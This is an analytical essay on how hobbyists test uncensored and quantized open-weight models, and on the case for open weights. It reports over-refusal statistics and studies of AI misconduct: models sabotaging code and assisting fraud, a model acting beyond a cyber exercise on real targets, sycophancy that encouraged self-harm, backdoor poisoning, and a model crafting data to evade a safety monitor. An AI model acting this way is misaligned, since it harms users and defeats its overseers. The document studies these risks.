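The original Qwen refused to answer 23 of 27 times when asked about the 1989 Tiananmen crackdown. The uncensored version never refused, and it was much more likely to accept that the army had fired on civilians. It still agreed that Taiwan is part of the People's Republic of China, with a probability of 0.77 in traditional characters, 0.98 in simplified characters and 0.80 in English. In some answers it used Beijing's official names for the events of 1989 as if they were neutral. A test of willingness to answer would show a large improvement, but a user who wanted an account free of Chinese government framing would still get some of that framing. Some of the change may have come from differences in compression, since parts of the uncensored file were stored at higher precision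 than in the original.

Nvidia's model had rarely refused anything before it was uncensored. Afterward, its political position barely changed, but it said yes more often. When it was asked in traditional Chinese characters whether Taiwan is a country, its probability of answering yes rose from 0.22 to 0.51. When it was asked whether Taiwan is part of the People's Republic, that probability rose from 0.42 to 0.60. Fafuła suggests that the optimism in the stock experiment may also reflect a general tendency to agree. Ko's result fits that idea, though it comes from a different model and a different uploader. If the idea is right, an uncensored model would give worse advice on matters unrelated to safety.

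The side effects of removing a model's refusals are not always harmful. In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026), researchers inserted a concept into a model's internal activity and tested whether the model could report that something had been inserted. Removing refusals improved detection in all five models, by 15 to 58 percentage points at each model's best setting. Picking the best setting exaggerates the benefit, and the average gain in one model was negligible.

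### Whether refusal measures safety

The evidence for hobbyists' arguments in favor of uncensored models varies, but their complaint about needless refusals is well founded, at least for older models. *SafeSearch* (2025) reports that Claude 3 models refused over 90% of the requests in OR-Bench, a set of harmless requests that sound dangerous, and Qwen 1.5 models refused over 40%. *SafeSearch*'s own system, built to be both safe and helpful, refused fewer than 15%, so a developer can reduce needless refusals without removing all the warranted ones.

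The case for using uncensored models in fiction rests mostly on taste and freedom. A horror writer, for example, can use a model that will describe a murder. In the r/LocalLLaMA threads that Lee and colleagues read, some members went further, defending erotic role-play as a safer alternative to conventional pornography, but the study didn't test that claim.

Security work is a stronger example, because people who defend computer systems need to know how attackers operate. In NPR's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'*, the head of an AI security company says unrestricted models can help with cybersecurity research and catching criminals, and a terrorism researcher says police might use them to simulate attacks. Neither estimates how common these uses are.

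Privacy is a good reason to run a model at home, but conversations with an ordinary open-weight model run there are just as private as those with an uncensored one. Privacy is a reason to remove a model's refusals only when the private material triggers them, as a therapist's notes about self-harm might.

The most important argument is that refusal is a poor measure of safety, and recent research largely supports it. *RefusalBench* (2026) tested models on biological research requests with different levels of risk. It scored them with Youden's J, which for two classes of request is

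J = share of dangerous requests refused − share of harmless requests refused

A model that refuses 90% of dangerous requests and 85% of harmless ones would have a J of only 0.05, while one that refuses 60% of dangerous requests and 5% of harmless ones would have a J of 0.55. Of the models tested, Kimi K2.6 refused most often and had a J close to zero. Grok 4.20 refused about half as often as Claude Opus 4.7 but had a higher J.

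Fewer refusals don't always mean more harmful answers. In *Do AI-for-Science Agents Preserve Model Safety?* (2026), GPT-6-Luna refused 46.0% of explicitly harmful requests and gave a successful harmful answer to 2.7%. DrugAgent, a research assistant running on the same model, refused only 8.7% but gave a successful harmful answer to 1.3%. Many answers neither refused the request nor gave useful help with a crime. The refusal count came from a search for typical phrases, so it missed answers that avoided the request with different wording.

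The same criticism applies to willingness scores. *Revisiting Over-refusal in Safety-aligned Large Language Models* (2026) points out that an answer that isn't a refusal may still be wrong, incomplete or unhelpful. A model that never refuses has a J of zero, as does one that refuses everything, because neither distinguishes dangerous requests from harmless ones. Showing that refusal rates are a bad measure of safety therefore doesn't show that uncensored models are safe. *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026) uses a better approach, sorting answers into refusals, safe compliance and unsafe compliance, and reporting needless refusals separately from harmful answers. A hobbyist board could do the same by adding a set of harmless requests and a set that almost everyone would want a model to refuse.

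Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, who develops a tool for making uncensored models, told NPR that AI is a tool much like a search engine, and objected to a few companies deciding what is acceptable. Evidence of misuse is still anecdotal. NPR reports that someone in a pro-ISIS chat room claimed to have used an uncensored model to research explosives, and that a member of a cybercrime forum recommended Weidmann's tool to another who wanted help with scam calls. Nobody can count such cases because the models run on private computers. The comparison with a search engine also leaves out the encouragement these models can give, which worried Samuel Hunter, the terrorism researcher, more than the information itself. Some of the uncensored models he had seen cheerfully encouraged a plan to build a bomb.

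## Safety properties that hobbyist tests leave unmeasured

Hobbyists test how readily a model answers, how well it writes, how much compression has changed its predictions, and whether its advertised scores are genuine. Safety researchers also look for hidden behavior planted in a model, the ability to help with a biological weapon or a cyberattack, misconduct when a model controls software, and harm to people who come to depend on it. The published descriptions of the UGI Leaderboard, *RP-Bench* and localbench mention no direct tests for any of these four risks.

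They also don't mention checking whether a quantized model is less safe than its original. Quantizers could fill this gap more easily than the others, since they already compare the two files.

### Compression and refusals

In 2024, DontPlanToEnd, who maintains the UGI Leaderboard, wrote that quant size didn't seem to affect a model's willingness much, but gave no figures. Two studies from 2026 suggest that this impression was roughly right for Q4_K_M, the format the board then used, but doesn't hold in general.

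*Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization* (Kadadekar, 2026) tested six small models in up to eight compressed formats each. As scored by an LLM judge, the refusal rates of Q4_K_M files differed from the originals' by at most 2.73 percentage points. The largest change at Q2_K was about 16 points. The worst results came from AWQ and GPTQ, two 4-bit formats outside the GGUF family. In seven of the eleven AWQ and GPTQ files, refusals of harmful requests fell by 12 to 68 points while automatic measures of text quality held steady or improved. The size of these drops depends on the scoring method. Under the LLM judge, the largest change in any GPTQ file was 51 points, not 68.

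In *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?*, Kaya (2026) compared three models of three to four billion weights with their quantized copies. On 400 jailbreak prompts, which try to trick a model into doing something it would normally refuse, the original Llama-3.2-3B complied 45.0% of the time and a 4-bit copy 34.8%. The copy also refused more harmless requests written in the same style, so it wasn't better at recognizing harm. But in a test designed to make refusing harder, Qwen2.5-3B's share of harmful replies rose from 18.0% to 24.2% after compression to 4 bits. The third model showed no significant change in either test.

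To find the cause, Kaya made copies with random errors of the same size as the rounding errors. These copies became more compliant in some cases and less in others, with an average change close to zero. The shifts therefore depended on the particular errors that rounding introduced, so two files with the same number of bits can behave differently. This may be one reason the two studies disagree about Llama 3.2 3B. Kadadekar's AWQ copy refused 23 points less often than the original, while Kaya's showed no significant change. The two studies also used different prompts.

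Kaya also found no significant shift from Q4_K_M in the two models that had shifted in another 4-bit format. This gives DontPlanToEnd's impression some support, but only for models of up to about seven billion weights. Kaya's Q4_K_M files also lacked an importance matrix, which many popular quants use. The language of the request may matter too. *Preserving Fairness and Safety in Quantized LLMs Through Critical Weight Protection* (2026) reports that nearly all the quantization methods tested made models less safe on harmful requests in languages other than English, especially Korean.

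### Why a small average divergence doesn't settle the matter

A low KL divergence does not rule out changes in what a model refuses, because the usual figure is an average over every position in a text, and a model often commits to refusing or complying in its first few words. *Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization* (2026) compressed the working memory of Qwen-2.5-7B to 4 bits and found 465 harmful prompts that the model had refused before and now complied with. In all 465 cases, the new reply differed from the old one starting at the first token. Mistral-7B had 50 such prompts, and in most of them the replies first differed between the second and tenth tokens.

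Suppose a model's replies are 500 tokens long, and a quant's KL divergence from the original model is 1.0 at the first token of each reply and 0.010 everywhere else. The mean is (1.0 + 499 × 0.010) / 500, or about 0.012. Most people who make quants would be pleased with that figure, even though the quant might begin many replies differently from the original. A test on Wikipedia articles could miss the problem, because the articles contain no requests to refuse. A high KL divergence also doesn't show whether the quant refuses more or less often than the original.

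In one experiment, Kaya built a copy of Llama-3.2-3B with only half the rounding error of actual quantization. Its perplexity on ordinary replies was about half a percent higher than the original's, which a tester could easily overlook, but its compliance rate on jailbreak prompts was 5.8 points lower. The copy saves no memory, so no quantizer would publish it.

KL divergence is still a useful warning. *Accuracy is Not All You Need* (2024) found that it correlates well with the share of test answers that change from right to wrong or from wrong to right. Accuracy can stay steady despite these changes. A high divergence is a good reason to test a file's refusals, but the test is still worth running when divergence is low.

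### Bias and truthfulness

Researchers usually test a quantized model for bias with multiple-choice questions, which don't show what the model writes when it isn't limited to set answers. In *QuantiBias*, Ferrara (2026) asked models to continue articles that opened with a stereotype, and counted how often they challenged it, corrected it or declined to continue. The test covered Qwen3.6-27B at eight levels of precision, Gemma 4 31B at six, and a 1-bit model trained from Qwen3.6-27B.

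Compression to 4 or more bits per weight changed the share of such rebuttals by less than five points, but compression to 2.8 bits or fewer reduced it by 25 to 54 points. Some of that drop occurred because Qwen's two smallest quants often just repeated the opening. The 1-bit model kept writing, and it endorsed the stereotype 17 to 20 points more often than the full-precision Qwen, depending on the judge. A 2-bit Gemma also kept writing, and its endorsements rose by 17 points according to one judge but only 5 according to the other. Scores on refusal and multiple-choice tests changed by only 3 to 8 points in these two models.

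Ferrara's work also shows that a file's label does not reliably indicate its risk. The two quantized files labelled 3-bit actually stored 4.01 and 4.31 bits per weight, and both passed.

Truthfulness seems to follow a similar pattern. *Quantized but Deceptive?* (2025) found that nearly all 4-bit models still judged simple true and false statements well, while a 2-bit version of Llama 3.1 8B did up to 40% worse. The hobbyists' rule of not going much below 4 bits therefore looks sensible for bias, truthfulness and exam scores. It is less reliable for refusals, which can change at 4 bits.

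### Hidden behavior in a fine-tune

A backdoor is behavior that a model shows only when a trigger, such as a certain name, appears in the prompt. Researchers study backdoors by planting them in small models and comparing their replies with and without the trigger. A hobbyist who downloads a stranger's fine-tune doesn't know what the trigger would be, and a backdoored model will look normal no matter how many prompts they try without it.

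Open models give more people the opportunity to plant harmful behavior. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) point out in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that these models often pass through many stages of modification and redistribution, and that one person could introduce such behavior at any stage. Even a careful test of the full-precision file may miss it. Kaya cites demonstrations of models that behave well until someone quantizes them.

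Inspecting the training data can also miss a backdoor. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned two small open-weight models on "poisoned" examples that had little effect by themselves, but the models learned a backdoor when clean examples of the same kind were added. After training on the poisoned examples alone, one model never answered in German. With the clean examples added, it answered in German 72% of the time when the prompt contained a certain name, and never otherwise. In a similar experiment on harmful behavior, the share of misaligned replies to prompts containing the trigger rose from 6.7% to 15.7%.

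The researchers made the poisoned data themselves, so the study shows that the effect can happen but doesn't measure how often it does. But hobbyists routinely combine public datasets, and someone who checks each one separately could miss an effect that appears only in the mixture.

In *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research*, Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues (2026) looked for gaps in automatic screening. They asked Claude to produce data that would teach a small model harmful behavior without alerting a safety monitor, and let it practice against that monitor. Claude succeeded after enough attempts, mostly by disguising the harmful lessons as fiction and role-play. Hobbyists who fine-tune models for role-play use a lot of fiction, so they could hardly avoid the problem by excluding fiction from their data. However, the experiment deliberately favored the attacker, and it provides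 no evidence that datasets in circulation contain similar material.

Harmful behavior can also appear without anyone planting it. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), researchers fine-tuned models to write insecure code, and the models then gave malicious advice on unrelated subjects. According to the summary that Willison quoted, the effect was strongest in GPT-4o and in an open-weight model, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct. Jailbroken models accept harmful requests, but these models behaved differently, so a willingness score could miss the change. It measures how a model responds to sensitive requests, not whether it gives harmful advice in response to ordinary ones.

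### Dangerous knowledge and skill

Professional evaluators try to measure what a model can do separately from which requests it refuses. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, tests hacking ability with "capture-the-flag" exercises, in which a model must retrieve protected data from a simulated network. One such test of Claude Mythos 5, a closed model, was run with Anthropic's usual cyber safeguards off, so they couldn't hide what the model could do. Tests of biological knowledge need specialists to write the questions and judge the answers, and there are good reasons not to publish a detailed test of weapons knowledge.

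Among the hobbyists' boards, the UGI Leaderboard comes closest to measuring whether a model can help someone commit a crime. One of its five subjects in 2024 was knowledge of activities that people generally frown upon. But a model can know facts about a crime without being able to give useful help, and a short question doesn't test whether the model can correct a beginner's mistakes over several days.

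This matters more as open models improve. Casper and colleagues cite estimates that the best open models trail the best closed ones by only 6 to 12 months. They also describe attempts to keep dangerous knowledge out of models by filtering their training data. Some attempts greatly reduced a model's knowledge of biological risks, but one, with OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss, was ineffective. Two models that never refuse could therefore differ greatly in how dangerous they are, but they would tie in a ranking by willingness to comply.

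Testing a model's hacking ability can be dangerous. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the UK AI Security Institute deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access, and in nine of 43 runs the model went beyond the exercise and took actions that affected real people and organizations. The institute no longer allows internet access by default. A hobbyist who copied the test would need to isolate the machine properly, which even professionals have failed to do.

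### Misbehavior by agents

An agent is a model that can act, for instance by running programs or sending email. Evaluators test an agent by giving it a task in a realistic setting and reading the record of what it did. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes et al., 2026) describes cases in which leading models sabotaged code and assisted fraud. A question-and-answer test can't reveal this kind of behavior.

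Some failures are common enough for hobbyists to find. If a model misbehaved in 21% of runs, as Mythos 5 did, a tester would have about a 69% chance of seeing the misbehavior at least once in five runs. Building the simulated network and understanding the logs would be harder than doing enough runs.

Testers need many runs to catch a rare failure. If a failure occurs with probability p in each run, the chance of seeing none in n runs is (1 − p)ⁿ, so a tester needs about 3/p runs for a 95% chance of seeing at least one, or about 3,000 runs for a failure that happens once in a thousand. Professional searches are larger still. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a scan of about 481 million transcripts for cases like four known ones, in which Claude models had broken into real systems during tests. Software picked out 9.2 million transcripts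 with signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed them. The scan found the same four incidents and no others as serious. Dividing four by 481 million would not give a useful failure rate, because most of those runs showed no sign of internet access.

These results all concern models from large laboratories, so they can't show how a hobbyist's fine-tune behaves with the same tools. Outsiders caught IQuest-Coder looking up the answers to programming tasks by reading its logs, but they were checking a suspicious score, not looking for misconduct in general. Hobbyists who wanted to look for misconduct could use Petri, a free open-source program from Anthropic that audits models in simulated settings.

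### Harm in long role-play

A person who talks to the same character every evening may come to depend on it, and someone in a crisis may get encouragement instead of help. To measure such harm directly, researchers would have to follow users for weeks and compare them with similar people who used the model differently or not at all. Testing the model in long conversations with simulated users in distress is much cheaper, but it can't show whether real users become lonelier.

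Role-play boards measure enjoyment and craft, usually over a few turns, and may even reward the wrong response. If a user makes a remark about suicide mid-story that seems sincere, a careful model might break character and ask about it. A voter who only wanted a good scene could prefer a model that continued the story, and an LLM judge told to reward staying in character could deduct points for the interruption.

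Casper and colleagues describe a case involving a closed model, GPT-4o. After OpenAI updated it in April 2025, outside evaluators found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, and OpenAI restored the earlier version. The case didn't involve a companion character, so it provides little evidence of how often role-play does harm. But it shows why testing before release matters more for open models. Developers can't recall copies already downloaded, and only the user sees a conversation on a home computer.

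### Why the gaps persist

Users test for problems they notice and find annoying, such as refusals or a model forgetting a character's name. Their tests miss backdoors, which stay hidden until someone types the trigger, and dependence on a companion model, because a user who is becoming dependent may be happy with it.

Small samples also hide real changes. An 8-bit copy of a model complies about as often overall as the original, but in Kaya's hardest test it changed the verdict on 3 to 10% of individual prompts, in both directions. Someone who tried only twenty prompts could see one or two such changes by chance. A true shift of ten points in the compliance rate would also amount to only two prompts, so many testers would reasonably conclude that nothing had changed.

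Cost and lack of expertise better explain why hobbyists don't test for biology, hacking and long-term harm than why they don't test the safety of quants. Kadadekar worked independently and without outside funding, and Kaya labelled 800 replies alone. A quantizer who already spends a day measuring KL divergence could also give the original and the quant a few hundred harmful and harmless requests and report how often each model refuses each kind.

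The larger obstacle is that hobbyist rankings don't reward good safety behavior. A model that correctly refuses to help build a bomb scores lower on a willingness leaderboard than one that agrees. Testing refusals would also slow down quantizers, who compete to publish first. Unless users start asking for these results, hobbyists have little reason to produce them.

### Boards that do measure more

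The UGI Leaderboard's political score is one exception, because it measures a leaning that users might not notice in ordinary conversation. Yau's board also has a safety ranking.

*Libra-Leaderboard* (Li, Han and colleagues, 2025) goes much further. The organization LibrAI and Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence in Abu Dhabi lead the project, with researchers from about a dozen other institutions, including Princeton and Tsinghua. The first release ranked 26 models from 14 organizations. Its 57 safety datasets cover openly dangerous requests, attempts to trick the model, conflicting instructions and harmless requests that a model might wrongly refuse.

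The board combines capability x and safety y, each on a scale from 0 to 1, into one score:

Score = 1 − √(((1 − x)² + (1 − y)²) / 2)

The formula measures how far a model falls short of perfect marks on both capability and safety. A model with 0.9 for capability and 0.5 for safety has the same average as one with 0.7 for each, but the formula gives it 0.64 and the balanced model 0.70. A simple average would let a developer fully make up for poor safety with better performance, but this formula does not.

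To deal with the problem of secret questions, Li and colleagues also plan to use a different sample of the safety data every three months and publish each sample once they have finished with it. Visitors can compare two unnamed models and vote separately on which was more helpful and which was safer. The first release left these votes out of the ranking because there were too few.

The board shows that models can be ranked on safety, but it is a professional project, and its first release covered mainstream models rather than volunteers' merges and quants. It tests replies to prompts, so it can't show how months of role-play affect someone, though its risk categories touch on dependence by including over-reliance and treating a chatbot as a human. Its tests also wouldn't reveal a backdoor with an unknown trigger.

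The table compares how hobbyists cover each property and gives the main reason:

| Property | Hobbyist coverage | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Political leaning | UGI Leaderboard score | Cheap to test, and users are interested |
| Refusals after quantization | An impression from 2024, but no regular test | Small average divergence looks reassuring |
| Bias and truthfulness after quantization | Little beyond general exam scores | The damage shows mainly in very small files and free writing |
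| Planted behavior | None on the main boards | The tester doesn't know the trigger |
| Dangerous skill in biology and hacking | Indirect, through questions on sensitive subjects | Tests need experts, restricted material and isolated machines |
| Misbehavior by agents | Occasional reading of logs to check a score | Tests need simulated settings and sometimes thousands of runs |
| Harm in long role-play | None, since votes reward enjoyment | Harm develops over weeks and in private |

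## Do these tests support the case for open weights?

Shortly before the UK's AI safety summit in 2023, more than 1,800 people signed Mozilla's *Joint Statement on AI Safety and Openness*. They included Yann LeCun of Meta, the security expert Bruce Schneier and a co-founder of Hugging Face. The signatories accepted that people could abuse open models, but said the same was true of closed ones. They argued that public access and scrutiny make technology safer.

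Companies made a similar argument in July 2026 in Microsoft's letter *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). It had 235 corporate signatories, according to Willison's *Open letters about AI development* (2026). They warn that closed models can "fail in ways that outsiders cannot detect", whereas open weights let many researchers and developers examine a model, find its vulnerabilities and build safeguards. Both sides have money at stake. The signatories include Hugging Face, Ollama, LM Studio and Unsloth, whose businesses depend heavily on open models, while Anthropic, which did not sign, sells closed models.

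The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the US Commerce Department, was more cautious. Its 2024 report, *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights*, concludes that the evidence was too weak either to justify restrictions or to rule out future ones. NTIA agreed with the advocates that published weights make it easier for neutral parties to audit a model and verify the developer's own safety tests. It considered access to the weights necessary for most useful testing, but not sufficient for thorough testing.

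Advocates of open weights argue that anyone can rerun a test, that the tested model stays the same, that outsiders can examine the model's weights as well as its answers, and that their findings lead to corrections. Hobbyists' tests support some of these claims much better than others.

### Rerunning a test

Hobbyists have often repeated tests by developers and other hobbyists without asking permission. Outsiders checked Reflection 70B's scores within two days of its launch, and Patodiya could rebuild broken files in Ollama's library from the original weights.

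But repeating a test exactly also requires the same questions and the same marking method. Only DontPlanToEnd can rerun the UGI Leaderboard, because the questions are secret. *RP-Bench* has public code, but its marks out of five come from Claude Sonnet 4, a closed model. If Anthropic withdraws that model, nobody can reproduce the marks, even for the open models on the board. An open-weight judge avoids this problem, and EQ-Bench has used one, GLM-5.3.

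"Anyone" is also an exaggeration. The largest Qwen3.5 model takes up about 800 gigabytes before compression, far more memory than a home computer has. A hobbyist would have to rent hardware, test a heavily compressed copy, or pay a company that hosts the model. Paying a host means using an API again. But several companies can host the same open model, so a tester who distrusts one can try another.

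### When the developer controls access

The best evidence for the advocates comes from a closed model, Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released in June 2026. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article in the newsletter The Batch, reports that several professional testers could not fully evaluate it.

Anthropic screened each prompt to Fable 5 with classifiers, programs that flagged questions about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, or the engineering of AI models. A flagged prompt never reached the model. In Anthropic's own apps, an older and weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered instead. Through the API, the tester got a refusal and could either count the task as a failure or have Opus 4.8 try it.

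Switches between models made it easy to credit the wrong one, because Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, recorded each switch in a separate log entry and not in the answer. On Agents' Last Exam, a test of long tasks, the evaluators reported that Fable 5 refused about 35% of tasks and that the switch to Opus 4.8 could happen mid-task. They had to search the logs to find out which model had done the work.

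Testers also had to choose how to score the refusals. Artificial Analysis, where the weaker model took over on about 8% of tasks, published a single blended score. Vals AI, a company that tests models on professional work, published scores calculated both ways. The problem continued with the next version, according to Vals AI's *Claude Fable 5.1* (2026), although by then Anthropic's newer Opus 5 could also answer the refused prompts:

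| Model and test | Substitute's answers counted (%) | Tasks with a substitute counted as failures (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Fable 5, overall Vals Index | 75.14 | 74.92 |
| Fable 5, GPQA Diamond (science) | 93.18 | 55.56 |
| Fable 5.1, Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 85.02 | 79.03 |
| Fable 5.1, SRE Bench | 22.90 | 10.69 |

The choice barely affected the overall index, but on GPQA Diamond it moved Fable 5 from second place to 94th. The higher rank includes another model's answers, and the lower one marks Fable 5 wrong on questions it never received, so neither rank measures its own knowledge of science.

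A tester could defend a score of 11%, 23% or 42% for Fable 5.1 on SRE Bench, depending on what the score is meant to measure. A substitute helped with 195 of the 262 tasks. The percentages in the table correspond to 60 passes, 28 of them without help. All 60 passes make up 23% of the 262 tasks, and the 28 unaided passes make up 11%. Those 28 are also 42% of the 67 tasks that Fable 5.1 did alone. Even the 42% is an uncertain measure of ability, because the tasks that the classifiers let through may have been easier than the rest.

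Anthropic also required every user of Fable 5 to let it keep prompts and outputs for 30 days. ARC Prize requires companies to keep none of the data from its tests, so it declined to run its private test on Fable 5. Someone testing an open model on their own machine doesn't have to negotiate data terms, because the questions stay on that machine.

The case is a limited argument for open weights because outsiders can evaluate closed models too, although the developer decides who may do it and on what terms. Later tests of Anthropic's models went more smoothly. ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) gives verified scores for a closed model that Anthropic released in July, although the testing window was so short that ARC Prize ran its newest test, ARC-AGI-3, at only one setting. Artificial Analysis (2026) had access to Fable 5.1 before its release, and substitutes produced only about 4% of the output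 in its main set of tests. The UK AI Security Institute tested Mythos 5 with its cyber safeguards off.

The Batch adds that turning off the classifiers for testers wouldn't settle the matter, because the scores would describe a version the public can't use. This is a good objection from a customer's point of view. A safety researcher would want to measure both what the model can do and how much the classifiers block.

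The classifiers were meant to stop people from using the model for cyberattacks or biological weapons. The developer of an open-weight model can publish similar filters alongside it, but as Casper and colleagues point out, anyone running the model can switch them off. This lets both testers and attackers use the model without interference.

### Whether the tested model stays the same

A downloaded file doesn't change, which is an advantage over an API. Outsiders could no longer investigate the model behind Reflection's API once the service had switched to another one. Anthropic can retune its classifiers at any time, which would change Fable's scores even if the model stayed the same. A company can also withdraw a closed model. The Next Web reports that Anthropic switched off two models worldwide after a US export-control order, because it had no practical way to enforce a rule about users'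 nationality on a shared cloud service. During the temporary shutdown, nobody outside the company could repeat earlier tests on those models.

Open models can disappear from public sites too. Marcoroni-7B-v3, the suspected source of contamination in a family of merges, was gone from Hugging Face by the time people wanted to examine it. Uploaders can also replace a file and keep its name, as Unsloth did with several quants. Testers can publish a hash, a short code computed from a file's contents that changes if any part of the file changes. Anyone with a copy of the file can then check that it is the one that was tested.

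A fixed file makes it possible to repeat a test exactly, but only if the tester also records the software and settings. The same file can behave differently on two machines if the template or cache setting differs.

Publishing a model's weights also doesn't guarantee that its scores came from those weights. The version of Llama 4 that did well in Chatbot Arena was not the one Meta released. Open weights still helped, because people could compare the released version with the one voters had liked.

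### How much an API can do

Many hobbyist tests don't use the weights directly. Testers send the model prompts and score its answers, which they can do just as well through an API. The UGI Leaderboard ranks Grok and Claude beside models that people run at home. *RP-Bench* includes GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, and RoleCall Studios prefers to reach even open models through a hosting service. A skeptic could say that if outside testing mostly means asking questions, companies only need to offer a good API.

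The argument is right about some tests and wrong about others:

| Kind of test | Whether an API is enough | What the weights add |
|---|---|---|
| Refusals and willingness | Yes, if the developer allows the prompts | The questions stay private |
| Role-play, by votes or an LLM judge | Yes | The model can't change between tests |
| Benchmark scores | Usually | The tester controls every setting |
| Memorized test questions | For word-for-word completion | The probabilities that CoDeC needs |
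| Damage from compression | No | The original and compressed versions to compare |
| Whether one model derives from another | Only for hints, such as how it splits words | A direct comparison of the weights |

Hobbyists have made most use of the weights to test compression. This is a somewhat special case, because the faults they look for mostly arise when volunteers convert models for home use. Someone who uses a closed model never has to choose between 26 versions of it. But the developer of a closed model may compress it to save money, and customers can't compare it with the original.

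The API argument also depends on the developer's cooperation. A company can refuse prompts, limit how many a tester sends, or withhold the probabilities. The Fable 5 case shows that even well-known professional testers can face such limits, and a volunteer with a pseudonym is less likely to negotiate an exception. Governments or customers could insist on better access for testers. In *Our position on open-weights models* (2026), Anthropic calls for mandatory safety testing of all sufficiently capable models, open and closed, before release. But testing by approved evaluators would not give hobbyists the freedom they have with a downloaded model.

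The NTIA's view that most useful testing requires the weights therefore looks too strong for hobbyist testing, though it fits academic research better. Lee and colleagues cite work in which access to the weights let researchers make stronger attacks on models and interpret them more thoroughly. Casper and colleagues credit the release of DeepSeek-R1 with allowing independent safety research on a model close to the best available at the time.

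Several of the most informative safety experiments of 2026 depended on changing a model's weights or its internal activity. An ordinary chat API would not have let Kaya add random errors to the weights or let the researchers who studied introspection insert concepts into a model's activity. Clarke and colleagues could have planted their backdoors through an API only if the developer offered fine-tuning.

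Advocates can reply to the skeptic that these researchers look inside a few models while amateurs test thousands from outside. The two kinds of work could complement each other. A volunteer who notices that one quant refuses much less than its original, for example, would give a researcher a good place to start. So far this is not an established practice, since hobbyists seldom measure the properties that safety researchers study. Some of the best recent work also falls between the two groups. Kadadekar, who had no outside funding, could compare the safety of dozens of compressed files because the models were free to download.

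### Weights without the training data

The NTIA lists data and source code, along with weights, as critical to holding developers accountable. The Homer and Soofi S cases show why the data matters, because people found the leaked questions in published datasets, not in the weights.

Members of r/LocalLLaMA disagree about how much a developer has to publish. Lee and colleagues call one group purists, and some of them say a model is open source only if others could rebuild it from its data and code. One member with a research background was frustrated that published work on language models was so hard to replicate. Pragmatists are content with any release they can use, which usually means the weights. Their position makes sense for someone who wants a working model, but the purists have the better argument when someone wants to check how a developer obtained a score.

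A missing training dataset also limits safety testing. A tester who suspects a backdoor can't search the data for odd examples and has to look for traces in the model's billions of weights instead. Casper and colleagues conclude that managing the risks of open models will require openness about research, methods and evaluations, not just weights.

Publishing everything would not be easy for developers, because training data may include copyrighted or personal material. But an advocate who promises that open weights alone will allow independent checking is promising too much.

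### Corrections, and copies that stay in use

Outsiders' findings led IQuestLab, Unsloth and the developers of Soofi S, among others, to correct or withdraw scores and files. Most of these corrections required little of the developers. An uploader can also decide to do less. For example, bartowski only added a warning about the faulty files.

Companies correct closed models too, sometimes more completely, as when OpenAI reversed its harmful GPT-4o update. Casper and colleagues contrast this with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from the same company with more than three million downloads a month. If someone found a similar fault in it, OpenAI could publish a better version but could not withdraw the copies people already had.

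The most serious objection to relying on outsiders to find flaws after release is that developers cannot take back published weights. The NTIA accepts this, and notes that Mistral released Mixtral 8x7b through BitTorrent, a file-sharing system with no central owner who could remove the model. Microsoft and the other signatories also concede that developers cannot control weights after release. Removing the original upload may not help much, since 10a Labs reports in *Uncensored Open-weight Models* that it found an average of 2.4 repackaged versions of each uncensored model.

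How much this matters depends on who wants the flaw fixed. If a quant writes broken code, its users have good reason to download a better one, and old copies will gradually fall out of use. If a model gives unusually good help with cyberattacks, the people who most want that help will keep the old copy. They may even learn which model to download from the published finding. Correction therefore works better for the faults hobbyists already look for than for the most dangerous ones.

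The risks grow as open models improve. *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* (Hedlin, 2026) cites a July 2026 estimate by the UK AI Security Institute that the leading open models were only four to seven months behind the best closed ones in cyber capabilities. The developer of a closed model can use those months to improve its safeguards, but once an open model catches up, anyone can have similar capabilities without safeguards.

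Advocates have several replies. The NTIA says a developer and its competitors can use an audit of one model to improve their next ones. The agency also recommends judging open models by their marginal risk, meaning the risk they add to what people could already do with closed models, search engines and other tools. If a released model offers an attacker nothing new, being unable to recall it does little harm. Defenders can use open models too, and the signatories of the July letter argue that people who protect computer systems need models as capable as the attackers'.

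In its response to the letter, Anthropic agrees that open models without dangerous capabilities are a public good. But its chief executive, Dario Amodei, disputes the assumption that wide access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. His example is biology, where a capable model might help someone create a dangerous virus quickly, while vaccines and other defenses would take years even if everything went well. The two sides could both be right about different fields, because finding a software flaw usually allows somebody to fix it, while finding dangerous knowledge about viruses in a model doesn't produce a vaccine.

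Hobbyists' tests can't resolve this disagreement, because they start after release and don't measure skill in biology or hacking. A developer could let outsiders test a model before deciding whether to publish the weights. Casper and colleagues suggest releasing models in stages, with limited access first, so that the developer can watch for unexpected uses and still change its plans. The developer would control the early tests, so they would lack some of the independence that advocates value, but their findings could still prevent a harmful release.

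### Checking quality and checking safety

The advocates' documents are largely about safety, but most of the hobbyists' successes concern quality. Hobbyists have found models that scored lower than advertised, broken compressed files, and leaked benchmarks. These findings help people choose a model and would support a narrower claim, that open weights make it harder to pass off a bad model as a good one.

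Quality claims are also easier to check than safety claims. One careful rerun was enough to show that IQuestLab's programming score was wrong. A claim that a model won't help with serious crimes covers every way of asking, so a single failure can disprove it, but even after a thousand refusals another wording might work. Testing such a claim takes someone who tries hard to make the model fail and has the expertise to tell whether a harmful answer would be useful.

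Safety claims about open models also have to cover how the models behave after people alter the weights. Even an accurate report that a model refuses nearly all dangerous requests applies only to the original weights. Casper and colleagues therefore want developers to test models under deliberate tampering, which most benchmarks leave out.

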